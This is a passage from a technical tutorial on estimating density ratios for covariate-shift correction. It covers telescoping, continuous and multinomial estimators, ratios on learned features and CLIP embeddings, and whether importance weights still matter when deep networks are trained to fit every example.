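With exact averages, the bracketed part cannot be negative, because it equals the integral of ŵ²(p − Cq). With sample averages, it becomes negative when the network's output is large at the deployment points and small at the training points. The corrected objective replaces the bracketed part with zero when it is negative. The remaining term is lowest at ŵ = 1/C, so increasing the network's output without limit no longer lowers the objective.

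The correction does not fully prevent memorisation. A network that outputs 1/C at every deployment point and zero at every training point still reaches the corrected objective's minimum, −1/(2C). The recommended training procedure offers some further protection, because when the bracket is negative on a batch of data, the update increases the bracket instead of lowering the objective. Kato and Teshima report similar results without this step.

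The table shows the networks' mean squared errors on the same Gaussians. The error given for the corrected network is the lowest from nine settings of the bound, and choosing the setting this way requires knowing the true ratio.

| Dimensions | Network, plain least squares | Network, corrected | Constant weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 2.69 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.72 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
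| 50 | 8.72 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.63 | 1.72 |

The correction prevents the plain network's large errors, but in 50 or more dimensions it barely improves on a constant estimate of the ratio. The difficulty is using 1,000 points from each distribution to identify the one coordinate out of 100 that matters.

Results on images look better. Kato and Teshima used estimated ratios to pick out one class of CIFAR-10 photographs from the other nine. With the same small network, their correction raised the average AUC over the five classes they report from 0.755 to 0.889. But AUC depends only on how the ratios rank the images, while weighting also requires accurate ratio values.

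### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a single classifier typically estimates the ratio well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, but often becomes severely inaccurate above that. They call this the density-chasm problem. When the distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so minimizing the loss does little to improve the estimate.

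In the 768-dimensional example at δ = 0.25, halving the log ratio everywhere leaves every classification decision unchanged and adds less than 0.001 nats to the expected log loss. But a true ratio of 10,000 is then estimated as 100, and the estimated KL divergence falls from 24 nats to 12.

Rhodes and colleagues isolated the effect of sample size in a one-dimensional test. The deployment distribution was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the training distribution had a standard deviation of 1. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor a failed optimiser could explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

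The estimate fails here because there is about a 1.6% chance that any of the 10,000 training inputs falls in the interval that holds 95% of deployment inputs. The KL divergence is only 13.3 nats, so the 20-nat limit is a rule of thumb. Sample size also matters, and exp(13.3) is about 600,000, far more than the 10,000 inputs available.

Weighting for covariate shift usually fails before the divergence reaches 20 nats. At that divergence, it needs about 490 million training examples by Chatterjee and Diaconis's estimate, even when the ratio is known exactly. The remedies for the density chasm were mostly designed for other uses of the ratio, such as measuring how strongly two variables depend on each other or modelling the density of images. An analyst can still use them to estimate how far apart two samples are.

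### Telescoping: a chain of easier ratios

Rhodes and colleagues replace one hard ratio with a product of easier ones. Let p_0 be the deployment distribution and p_m the training distribution, with intermediate distributions, or "waymarks", between them. Then

q(x)/p(x) = p_0(x)/p_1(x) · p_1(x)/p_2(x) · … · p_(m−1)(x)/p_m(x).

The procedure has three steps:

1. Pair deployment inputs x_0 with training inputs x_m at random, and mix each pair into x_k = √(1 − α_k²)·x_0 + α_k·x_m, with α_k rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, replace one block of coordinates at a time instead.
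2. Train a classifier to separate each intermediate sample from the next. The classifiers share most of one network, and training minimises the average of their log losses.
3. Evaluate all the log ratios at the same input x and add them up.

In the 768-dimensional example, every mixture is a Gaussian with unit covariance, and only its mean changes. The KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between the means, so splitting the shift at δ = 0.25 into ten equal steps reduces the divergence from 24 nats to 0.24 per step. Each classifier is then trained on two samples that overlap heavily. But the product of the ten ratios is still the original ratio, so the 10,000 training points still have the same very uneven weights.

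In the one-dimensional test, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also estimated the ratio between two Gaussians, one with coordinates correlated in pairs and the other with independent coordinates. The single classifier became severely inaccurate when the KL divergence between them exceeded 20 nats, while telescoping stayed accurate up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions.

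A test of telescoping on handwritten digits modeled the images by multiplying a simple known density by an estimated ratio. A better model needs fewer bits per pixel. Starting from a Gaussian at 2.01 bits, a single classifier reached 1.99 and telescoping reached 1.35. Starting from a neural density model at 1.12 bits, the single classifier reached 1.10 and telescoping reached 1.09. Telescoping helped when the starting density was far from the data, but made almost no difference when it was already close. Varying the number of waymarks from 5 to 30 changed the results by at most 0.03 bits.

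Chen and colleagues point out that every intermediate ratio adds its own error. If each of ten log ratios is too high by 0.1 at some input, the weight there is 2.7 times its true value.

### The continuous version

More waymarks mean more classifiers to train and evaluate. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, take the number of waymarks to infinity. Their distributions p_t change smoothly from deployment at t = 0 to training at t = 1, and one network s(x, t) learns the "time score", the rate at which log p_t(x) changes with t. Adding up the changes gives

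log w(x) = −∫ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the mean in the example moves linearly from δ to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. At the training mean, x = 0, the time score is 768δ²(1 − t). For δ = 0.25, the score falls from 48 to 0 and integrates to 24, which gives the correct value of log w, −24.

The network should minimise the squared error between s and the true time score, which is unknown. As in least-squares ratio fitting, the unknown part drops out, this time through integration by parts. With equal weight on all times, the objective becomes

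E[s(x, t)² + 2 ∂s(x, t)/∂t] + 2E_q[s(x, 0)] − 2E_p[s(x, 1)],

where the first expectation is over random times and inputs drawn from p_t. Samples can estimate every term.

In Choi and colleagues' tests on Gaussians with correlated pairs, the continuous method gave estimates close to the true values from 40 to 320 dimensions. It was more accurate than telescoping throughout that range, and a single classifier failed completely above 40 dimensions. On the digits, the continuous method reached 1.33 bits when starting from the Gaussian, compared with 1.35 for telescoping. Training was unstable until they adjusted how often each time point was sampled, and it took longer when the distributions were further apart. They did not establish which path between the distributions is best.

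### Multinomial classification and its objection to telescoping

Telescoping trains each classifier on two neighbouring samples but evaluates all of them at the same input. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found that it did no harm in their experiments, which they thought might be because the classifiers shared a network. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, argue that the mismatch can be serious. They placed three waymarks between two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. Each classifier was accurate on the samples it was trained on, but not on samples from the two original distributions, and the combined ratio was wrong.

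This objection matters for covariate shift because the analyst needs the ratio at the training inputs, but the classifiers at the deployment end of the chain were fitted without any inputs like them. If the log ratio is linear, as in the 768-dimensional example, a linear classifier can still extrapolate correctly. There is no such guarantee for a neural network.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier on all the samples at once. The classes are deployment, training and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The classifier gives each class c a score h_c(x), and the probability of the class is proportional to its share of the data times exp(h_c(x)). At the optimum, the ratio follows from two of the scores:

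log w(x) = h_deployment(x) − h_training(x).

The auxiliary samples give the classifier data in the gap between the two distributions, and every score is fitted on samples from all the classes. In one dimension, the auxiliary class was a single wide Cauchy distribution. With 100,000 samples and two Gaussians whose KL divergence was 200 nats, this method estimated 203 nats, telescoping estimated 136, and a single classifier estimated 22.

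The next table gives the estimated divergence in nats for Gaussians with correlated pairs. The means also differ in the second row for each dimension. The last column gives estimates from an earlier method that first passes both samples through an invertible neural network.

| Dimensions | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial | Invertible map, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
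| 40 | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| 40 | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 | 13.9 |
| 160 | 40 | 21.5 | 34.1 | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| 160 | 136 | 24.9 | 69.3 | 133.6 | 13.7 |
| 320 | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 | 9.2 |
| 320 | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 | 10.5 |

The single classifier's estimate never exceeds 29 nats, whatever the true value. Telescoping does fairly well when only the correlations differ and badly when the means differ too. The invertible map does not help because it leaves the density ratio, and therefore the KL divergence, unchanged. Only a map that discards information, such as a reduction to fewer dimensions, can bring the distributions closer.

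Srivastava and colleagues also tried Kato and Teshima's correction on the 40-dimensional case, where the true divergence was 100, and the best estimate was 1.6. One likely reason is that the correction assumes an upper bound on the ratio. If the estimated ratio never exceeds 20, for instance, the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 20, or about 3 nats.

The multinomial classifier had an advantage in these tests because its scores were quadratic functions, the right form for Gaussians. It also did well with heavier-tailed distributions and a mixture, estimating 98 nats for a true value of 106 and 114 for a true value of 103. There is no bound on its error, and the results depend on the choice of auxiliary distributions.

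A good estimate of the divergence is also weaker evidence of accurate weights than it seems, because the divergence averages log w over deployment inputs, whereas the weights apply at training inputs. Even at deployment inputs, the ratio can be far off. In the 320-dimensional case, the estimate exceeded the true value of 80 nats by 7.8, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 2,300 in the ratio. Rescaling the weights removes only the part of the error that is common to all of them.

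### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly reduced the computation that continuous methods need. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses secants, the average rates of change over an interval, instead of the rate at each instant. In a test with a true value of 30 nats, it reached a mean squared error of 0.18 with two network evaluations, while earlier methods needed more than five times as much computation for similar accuracy. With two evaluations, the reported error of Choi and colleagues' method was as high as 1,216. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole integral in a single step, partly with exact formulas.

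*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* describes the density chasm as the case where samples from one distribution carry little information about the other, and notes that all the usual remedies need samples from both. Newer estimators have the same problem. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that its method may struggle when the two distributions hardly overlap. It recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for both samples, because extreme values in either direction reveal the problem.

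Another approach is to estimate a bounded quantity. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) finds that estimates of the ordinary ratio can fall far below the true value even for one-dimensional Gaussians, and uses the relative ratio with α = 0.5, which never exceeds 2. The bound makes the estimate more stable, but it does not make the weights usable when the shift is large. In the 768-dimensional example at δ = 0.25, only about three of 10,000 training inputs have a relative ratio above 1.

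## Images and text: estimating the ratio on learned features

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so analysts rarely estimate the density ratio on the pixels. They map each input x to a much shorter vector of features, z = f(x), usually with a pretrained neural network, and estimate the ratio of the test and training densities of z. The resulting weights are more even and easier to estimate, but they may no longer correct the training loss for the shift.

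### What the feature ratio is

Write w_f(z) for the deployment density of the features divided by their training density. For any function g of the features,

E_q[g(z)] = E_p[w(x)g(z)] = E_p[E_p[w(x) | z] · g(z)].

The first step is the identity that justified weighting the loss, and the second averages w over the training inputs that share the same z. Since this holds for every g,

w_f(z) = E_p[w(x) | z].

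The feature ratio is therefore the average true ratio among training inputs with the same features. The second moment of w splits accordingly:

E_p[w²] = E_p[w_f²] + E_p[Var_p(w | z)].

The last term is never negative, so the second moment of the feature weights is at most that of the true weights, and in large samples their effective sample size is at least as large. Wang and Rudin (2017) prove this inequality for linear projections in *Dimension Reduction for Robust Covariate Shift Correction*.

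If f gives categories B and C the same features, both get a ratio of 2, as with the calibrated classifier that could not distinguish them. The second moment falls from 2.87 to 1.67, so the effective sample size of 200 training points rises from 70 to 120. The effect is much larger in high dimensions. If the features keep only 20 of the 768 coordinates in the Gaussian example with δ = 0.1, the second moment falls from 2,165 to 1.22, and the effective sample size of 10,000 points rises from about 5 to about 8,200.

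The price is a bias in the weighted loss. With L(x) again the expected loss at x,

E_q[L] − E_p[w_f L] = E_p[Cov_p(w(x), L(x) | z)].

The bias is the covariance between the true ratio and the expected loss among inputs with the same features, averaged over the training distribution. It is zero if either w or L depends on x only through z. Neither does when B and C are merged. C has both the higher ratio and the higher loss, so the estimated deployment loss is too low.

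If the predictor takes only z as its input and z contains all the information in x about the label, L depends on z alone. Statisticians call such features sufficient. Wang and Rudin bound the bias by a product of two terms. The first measures how much the two distributions still differ among inputs with the same features, and the second measures how much the loss varies among those inputs. The second term includes variation from noisy labels, so the bound can be positive even when the features are sufficient and the bias is zero.

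### When the features drop what shifted

Suppose a model judges from photographs whether an animal is awake. Only the time of day shifts between training and deployment, and the model's features contain no information about it because they come from a network trained with random changes of brightness.

| | Training share | Deployment share | True ratio | Animals awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 20% |
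| Night | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 80% |

A model that always predicts "asleep" is wrong on 26% of the training photographs and 56% of the deployment photographs. Weighting the training errors by the true ratio gives the correct deployment error of 56%. But the features have the same distribution in both samples, so the feature ratio is 1 everywhere and the estimate stays at 26%. Retraining with the feature weights also leaves the prediction at "asleep", whereas the true weights would switch it to "awake", which is wrong on only 44% of the deployment photographs.

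The covariate shift assumption holds for the photographs here but not for their features. Among photographs with the same features z, the share of animals awake rises from 26% to 56% between the training and test data. The usual checks on the weights cannot detect this, because the weights average 1, the effective sample size equals the full sample size, and every feature average matches.

If time of day were unrelated to the label, dropping it would have no downside. The effective sample size of the 200 photographs would be 53 under the true weights and the full 200 under the feature weights.

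Bias requires both conditions, and an analyst who still has the original inputs can test each one. If a domain classifier that uses more of x has a lower held-out log loss than one that uses only z, part of the shift lies outside z. If the dropped variables help predict the model's loss on labelled training examples, L depends on more than z. In the photograph example, testing average brightness would be enough to reveal the problem.

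### Invertible maps

One way to avoid the bias is to use features that lose no information about the input. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) uses a normalising flow, an exactly invertible neural network whose output has the same length as its input. The flow divides both densities at x by the same factor, the local change in volume, so the factor cancels in the ratio and w_f(f(x)) = w(x).

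The procedure pools the two samples and trains the flow by maximum likelihood, so that the pooled features resemble a standard Gaussian. Any ratio estimator can then use the features. The true weights and the KL divergence don't change, but the estimate can improve because a single kernel width suits compact, Gaussian features better than irregularly shaped data. When Choi and colleagues trained the flow only to help a classifier separate the two samples, the estimated ratios were poor, so the maximum-likelihood step seems to matter.

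Their image experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. They added images from a generative model to the training set and used a domain classifier to weight them towards the distribution of real images.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.756 |
| Generated images only | 0.557 |
| Both, unweighted | 0.767 |
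| Both, weights estimated on pixels | 0.765 |
| Both, weights estimated on flow features | 0.784 |

Weights estimated from the pixels gave no gain, while weights estimated from the flow features added 1.7 percentage points. The results average only three runs, but the standard errors are at most 0.007.

On small tabular datasets, the effect of flow features depended on the estimator. With KMM, they gave the lowest error on the breast-cancer data for nearly every setting of the support vector machine, but with KLIEP they made no difference. On blood-transfusion data, the error was about 0.235 whether the weights were estimated on flow features, estimated on the original inputs, or left out. On wine-quality data, the unweighted classifier was slightly better than both weighted ones.

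Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training a flow on large images can also be harder than estimating the ratio. Tests by Srivastava and colleagues showed that a flow helps little when the distributions are far apart.

### Searching for the directions that shifted

The ratio is also unchanged if the features drop only what did not shift. Least-squares hetero-distributional subspace search (LHSS) looks for a few linear combinations of the inputs that contain the whole difference between the samples. By the split of the second moment, E_p[w_f²] never exceeds E_p[w²], and equals it exactly when w depends on x only through z. The best projection is therefore the one with the largest E_p[w_f²]. uLSIF estimates this quantity, because the minimum of its objective is −½E_p[w_f²].

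The search alternates between two steps:

1. Project both samples onto the current directions and fit uLSIF there.
2. Adjust the directions to increase the estimated second moment, keeping them at right angles to each other.

The problem is not convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum. With many features it can also find differences due to chance, so the analyst should score the chosen projection on held-out data.

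Volker's R package implements the method as `lhss()`. In *Direct Density-Ratio Estimation with Dimensionality Reduction via Hetero-Distributional Subspace Analysis*, Yamada and Sugiyama (2011) report that a related search compares favourably with existing estimators in accuracy and computing time.

These searches assume that the shift is confined to a few directions, as in Kato and Teshima's test, where only one coordinate shifted. But Wang and Rudin object that the subspace they find is the wrong one for correcting covariate shift. By construction, it has the smallest effective sample size of any subspace of its dimension. In the 768-dimensional example, a search that worked perfectly would return the sum of the coordinates, which leaves the weights as uneven as before. In the photograph example, the search would select time of day whether or not time of day affected the label.

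### Features chosen for the prediction

Wang and Rudin instead choose directions that predict the outcome. Their model is a linear predictor that first projects the inputs onto a few directions, often just one. With one direction, the ratio is estimated on the predictor's own output, up to scale. For a projection A, the procedure runs uLSIF on the projected samples, fits the predictor with the resulting weights w_i, and computes

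Σ_i w_i · (loss on example i) + λ Σ_i w_i² + a penalty on the coefficients.

Gradient descent then changes A to lower this total, using a gradient that includes the dependence of both the weights and the predictor on A. The λ term penalizes projections that give a small effective sample size.

The one-dimensional method was tested on simulated data with 12 independent variables, all of which shifted, though only X_1 and X_2 affected the outcome. The other ten were mostly negative in training and mostly positive in deployment, which makes the second moment of the full ratio about 5 billion, too large for any realistic training sample. The second moment of the ratio for X_2 alone is 2. The outcome followed a V-shaped curve in X_2, and deployment covered only one arm of the V, where a straight line fits well. Weighting on all 12 variables often did worse than no weighting, while the one-dimensional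 method found X_2 and had a mean absolute error of 0.14 with 200 points.

In a second simulation, X_2 equaled either X_1 or −X_1 in the training data but was independent of X_1 in deployment. Reweighting one variable does not undo this link, so the method gave X_1 and X_2 almost equal importance and the error rose to 0.22. The paper presents this as a case of crippling bias. It also lacks overlap, because the training points lie on two diagonal lines and the deployment points fill a square, so weighting by the full ratio could not have worked either.

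Wang and Rudin conclude that reducing the dimension helps "sometimes but not always" on real datasets. One application was predicting depression among 18- to 24-year-olds from 27 survey variables, using labelled data from all ages. Projecting to one dimension beat ordinary weighting when labels were scarce, but its advantage shrank as the number of labelled people grew to 1,500. A model trained only on 18- to 24-year-olds did far worse than the others, since that group makes up only about a tenth of the sample.

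Newer work also uses the predictor's output. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* assumes that the outcome depends on x only through one linear score, and replaces the ratio for x with the ratio for that score. If this assumption is correct, the expected loss of any rule based on the score depends only on the score, so the bias disappears.

Neural networks can learn more flexible features. *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction* (2019) addressed the problem of unstable ratios in high dimensions by combining sufficient features with KMM. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, extend this approach to features learned by a network. They use separate parts of the data for three stages:

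1. Train a network on labelled training data to produce d features that depend strongly on the label, with a penalty that pushes the features towards independent Gaussians.
2. Fit a domain classifier with bounded log odds to the features of both samples.
3. Train the final predictor on the features, with weights from the classifier.

The gap between the predictor's deployment loss and the best possible loss has a proven upper bound that shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size, β measures smoothness and d is the number of learned features. Without the features, d is the number of original inputs. For β = 2, halving this bound still takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data with ten features, but it takes 2³⁸⁶ times as much with 768 inputs.

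The rate assumes that the learned features are sufficient. A more general bound drops this assumption by adding terms for the lost information and for the resulting change in the relation between features and labels. The features may be insufficient because the first stage uses only training labels. If one training photograph in a thousand were taken at night, retaining the time of day would barely improve the fit, so the network might discard it even if most deployment photographs were taken at night.

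Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of their procedure on six synthetic and real datasets. The variant that combined learned features with weights estimated on those features had the highest mean accuracy.

### Frozen embeddings

Most analysts take features from a network that somebody else has trained. They run every image or text in both samples through the network and record the network's internal vector for it, called an embedding. They then estimate the weights by fitting a penalised logistic regression or applying a kernel method to the embeddings.

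The length of the embedding still affects the noise in the estimated log ratio. When the distributions are nearly identical, the large-sample formula from the discussion of high dimensions implies that reducing 768 features to the 50 principal components with the most variance cuts this noise to about a quarter. But those components may not contain the shift or predict the label.

An embedding can also retain information that is irrelevant to the label. A general-purpose network may encode blur, compression or camera type, and a domain classifier can use these features to separate the samples completely, so overlap fails. Dropping such features is better than penalising the classifier until its weights look reasonable.

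The evidence on recent embeddings mostly concerns evaluation. Weights from domain classifiers improved Meghrazi and Li's estimates of error rates on corrupted images, at least where the samples were not nearly separable. Ordinary KMM on molecular embeddings more than halved the average coverage gap of prediction sets. Laghuvarapu and colleagues caution that the results depend on the quality of the embeddings and the kernel settings, and that other kinds of data remain to be tested.

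The earlier gains on Japanese word segmentation and Amazon reviews show that weighting can help with text, but those experiments used simpler features and give little evidence of whether it helps with the embeddings of current language models.

### A text prompt instead of a deployment sample

Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, obtain weights without a deployment sample. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its own caption more similar embeddings than an image and another image's caption. This is a classification problem, so its best solution is again a density ratio:

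p(image | text)/p(image) = exp(a · similarity)/Z(text).

Here a is a learned scale, and Z does not depend on the image. If a prompt such as "A photo of pets" describes the deployment images, the density ratio is proportional to exp(a · similarity to the prompt).

Uchiyama and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to weight the 12 million image–caption pairs in the CC12M dataset, then trained a new CLIP model on the weighted pairs. They did this for food, pets and flowers, using one prompt for each. Weighting improved accuracy over unweighted training on all three test sets. For pets, the gain was 2 to 8 percentage points after four to six passes through the data.

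Uchiyama and colleagues used weights much flatter than the estimated ratio. They reduced CLIP's scale a from almost 100 to 10 because larger weights caused numerical overflow. Since exp(10s) is the tenth root of exp(100s), this is a strong form of Shimodaira's compromise, which raises w to a power below 1. If one image's similarity to the prompt is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large instead of 22,000 times.

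They expect a larger scale to improve the results further, but it would also reduce the effective sample size. If the similarities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, the effective sample size of the 12 million pairs falls from about 11 million at a scale of 10 to about 1,500 at a scale of 100, far too few to train such a model. An intermediate scale may do better than 10, but the full ratio would probably do worse than no weighting.

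### Do large networks respond to weights?

Large networks can often fit every training example, so importance weights no longer determine which examples they fit at the expense of others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, a larger weight on dogs led to more predictions of "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared at most weight ratios. For each weighting, they took a vote among nine models with different random starts. The resulting predictions agreed on 82% of test labels on average across weightings, while models that differed only in their random start agreed on 78%.

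The effect also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. A penalty on the squared coefficients restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not.

The shape of the loss explains the fading. Let m be an example's margin, which is the model's score with a positive sign if the prediction is correct. For a large margin, the weighted logistic loss is close to

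w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the model can separate the training data, continued training makes the margins grow without limit, and a difference of 5.5 becomes negligible. A penalty on the coefficients stops this growth and so preserves some of the weight's effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) develop a formal theory of this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how, when training stops after a limited number of steps, the weights can still affect the error through the margins and the balance between the two distributions.

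Another remedy is to use a loss that falls more slowly. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that with a polynomial tail, such as 1/m^k, the weights change the linear classifier that training approaches, and reports that such losses also help neural networks under distribution shift. For very high-dimensional linear models, *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that examples with Q times the weight end up with scores Q^(1/(k+2)) times as large. For Q = 256, the factor is 6.3 with k = 1 and 2.5 with k = 4, so the weights have more effect when the loss falls more slowly.

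Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than weighting individual inputs by an estimated density ratio. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, reproduced the fading of the weights' effect and added a test of covariate shift. The models had to separate animals from vehicles, and the mix of cats and dogs (or cars and trucks) differed between training and test. Vo knew the correct weights. Weighting made no difference, but every model had a test accuracy of about 50%, including one trained without any shift. Since a similar network reaches over 80% on the harder task of telling cats from dogs, the result is more likely due to a fault in the experiment than a failure of weighting.

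The fading of the weights' effect matters most when a large classifier trains until it fits all its labels. CLIP had probably not fitted all 12 million pairs after a few passes, which may be why weights changed the outcome there. A small regularised predictor on frozen embeddings usually cannot fit every example, so it still responds to weights. When the weights are used only to estimate accuracy or to set the threshold for prediction sets, they multiply losses or scores on held-out examples, so it doesn't matter how the network responded to weights in training.
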